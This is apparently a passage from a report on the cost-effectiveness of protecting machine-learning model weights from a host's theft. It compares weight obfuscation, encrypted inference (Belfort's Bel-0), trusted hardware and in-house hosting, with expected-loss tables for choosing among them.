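Some methods of disguising the parameters, such as the equivariant encryption proposed in *Encrypted Large Model Inference* (2025), are meant to add very little to the running cost. If they achieve this, they would be as attractive as trusted hardware on cost alone.

But suppose the disguise adds $100 a year to the cost of renting, and an attack as effective as ArrowRevelio would undo it 99 times in 100. If a successful theft would lose the owner $500,000 and the yearly chance of an attempt is 1%, the expected loss without the disguise is $5,000 a year. The disguise would prevent 1% of that loss, or $50 a year, which is less than its price.

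Slower disguises exceed the slowdown ceiling of 54 and still let the host recover the weights. ArrowCloak, for example, has a slowdown factor of about 150.

An owner might still use a simple disguise to stop employees who would copy a readable file but wouldn't attack a scrambled one. No study has measured how many thefts this prevents, so the owner would have to guess its value. A guess might be enough to justify a disguise that takes only a few hours of work, but the disguise does not make an otherwise unacceptable host safe.

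### The price of an encrypted language model

We can estimate the price of encrypted text generation from Belfort's Bel-0. Hiding the weights of a model of this size would probably cost at least as much, because Bel-0 leaves them readable.

The single-user preview runs on eight GPUs and produces 1.7 tokens a second. If each GPU costs $4 an hour, that is about 190 tokens per dollar. Belfort estimates from its own benchmarks that several users sharing one GPU could get 2,800 tokens per dollar, about 15 times as many, but it does not plan to offer shared use until 2027.

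At 2,800 tokens per dollar, the encrypted model costs $357 per million tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of running a larger model without encryption on the same type of GPU at $0.07 per million tokens when each user receives 53 tokens a second. The encrypted model therefore costs about 5,100 times as much per token, although it has about a ninth as many parameters.

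The two figures are not fully comparable. SemiAnalysis counts input and output tokens together and uses the costs of a very large company that owns its GPUs. A smaller company pays more, especially if its GPUs are often idle. SemiAnalysis's figure for the older H100 is $0.22, which reduces the ratio to about 1,600. The ratio would be higher if the unencrypted service used a model as small as Bel-0's.

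A classifier's cost is easier to judge per email than per token. If Belfort's estimate applies equally to the prompt and the answer, reading a 100-token email would cost about 3.6 cents. The preview's speed implies a similar cost of 4.4 cents, for five seconds on eight GPUs. A million emails would cost $36,000 to $44,000, compared with about $7 at SemiAnalysis' unencrypted price.

An email provider couldn't pay 4 cents for every message, but that price may be acceptable for a sensitive contract. A clerk earning $30 an hour who took one minute to sort the contract would cost 50 cents. Belfort suggests using Bel-0 for jobs such as classifying documents overnight. Bel-0 is limited to 128 tokens per prompt, so unless the contract was very short, the user would have to divide it into many prompts and pay for each.

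De Poorter, Belfort's chief executive, writes that the company's planned hardware aims to make encrypted AI cheaper than running models in-house by 2029. This is a forecast by a company that would sell the hardware. It can be turned into a required rate of improvement by assuming what in-house running costs:

| In-house cost compared with SemiAnalysis' figure | In-house cost per million tokens | Improvement Bel-0 needs | Improvement per year over three years |
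|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $0.07 | 5,100-fold | 17-fold |
| 20 times as high | $1.40 | 255-fold | 6.3-fold |
| 100 times as high | $7 | 51-fold | 3.7-fold |

The last row describes a company whose expensive GPUs are idle nearly all the time. Belfort has the best chance of reaching its target with such customers. Belfort says Bel-0 is already more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes, so large gains are possible. But the table keeps in-house costs fixed, and better GPUs and smaller models would reduce those too. In 2026, Lim and colleagues, who are university researchers, still described private language-model inference as an emerging research area.

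Even if Belfort reaches its target, encrypted AI will still have to compete with trusted hardware. At an overhead of 5%, trusted hardware adds about a third of a cent to SemiAnalysis' $0.07. Customers would have to value encryption's extra protection against physical attacks enough to pay the difference.

### The cheapest adequate choice

An owner also has to count the losses it expects after paying for protection. The best choice is the one with the lowest total of running costs and expected losses. For a model that needs 520 hours of GPU work a year, ordinary renting costs $2,080, trusted hardware $2,184 and an owned GPU $17,520. If trusted hardware stops nine attempts in ten and running in-house stops the host completely, the owner can calculate how large the possible loss must be to justify each step up:

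| Chance that the host attempts a theft in a year | Rent with only a contract if the loss would be below | Use trusted hardware up to | Run in-house above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $116,000 | $153 million | $153 million |
| 1% | $11,600 | $15.3 million | $15.3 million |
| 10% | $1,160 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

These thresholds depend more on the chance of an attempt, which the owner knows little about, than on the speed of the hardware. Staff costs also matter a lot. If trusted hardware needed another $5,000 of work a year, at a 1% chance of theft the lower threshold would rise from $11,600 to about $567,000, and the upper threshold would fall to about $10.3 million. A provider that would lose $500,000 should then rely on a contract.

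The next table uses the same hardware prices and assumes a 1% chance each year that the host attempts a theft. It leaves out extra staff costs except where noted.

| Classifier and volume | Loss if the host copies it | Cheapest adequate choice | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spam filter, 10 million emails a month | $500,000 | In-house, on existing mail servers | If the provider has no suitable machine, trusted hardware |
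| Small fraud network, 1 million checks a month | Any amount | In-house, on the machine that would have decrypted the answers | If the owner must run it on another organisation's machine, see the last row |
| Large model, 10 hours of GPU work a week | $5,000 | Ordinary rented GPU with a contract | If an attempted theft is ten times as likely, trusted hardware |
| Large model, 10 hours of GPU work a week | $500,000 | Trusted hardware | If it needs $5,000 more staff time a year, a contract |
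| Large model, 10 hours of GPU work a week | $50 million | In-house, even with the GPU mostly idle | If an attempted theft is ten times less likely, trusted hardware |
| Large model, GPU busy all year | Any amount | In-house | If owning a GPU costs more than about $4 an hour, renting |
| Large model, nine extra GPUs for three days a year | $500,000 | Trusted hardware during the peak | If the host might open the servers, extra in-house GPUs or slower service |
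| Small classifier that must run on an untrusted organisation's machine | High, with physical attacks likely | Homomorphic encryption, with the owner decrypting the answers | If the owner can rely on physical safeguards, trusted hardware |
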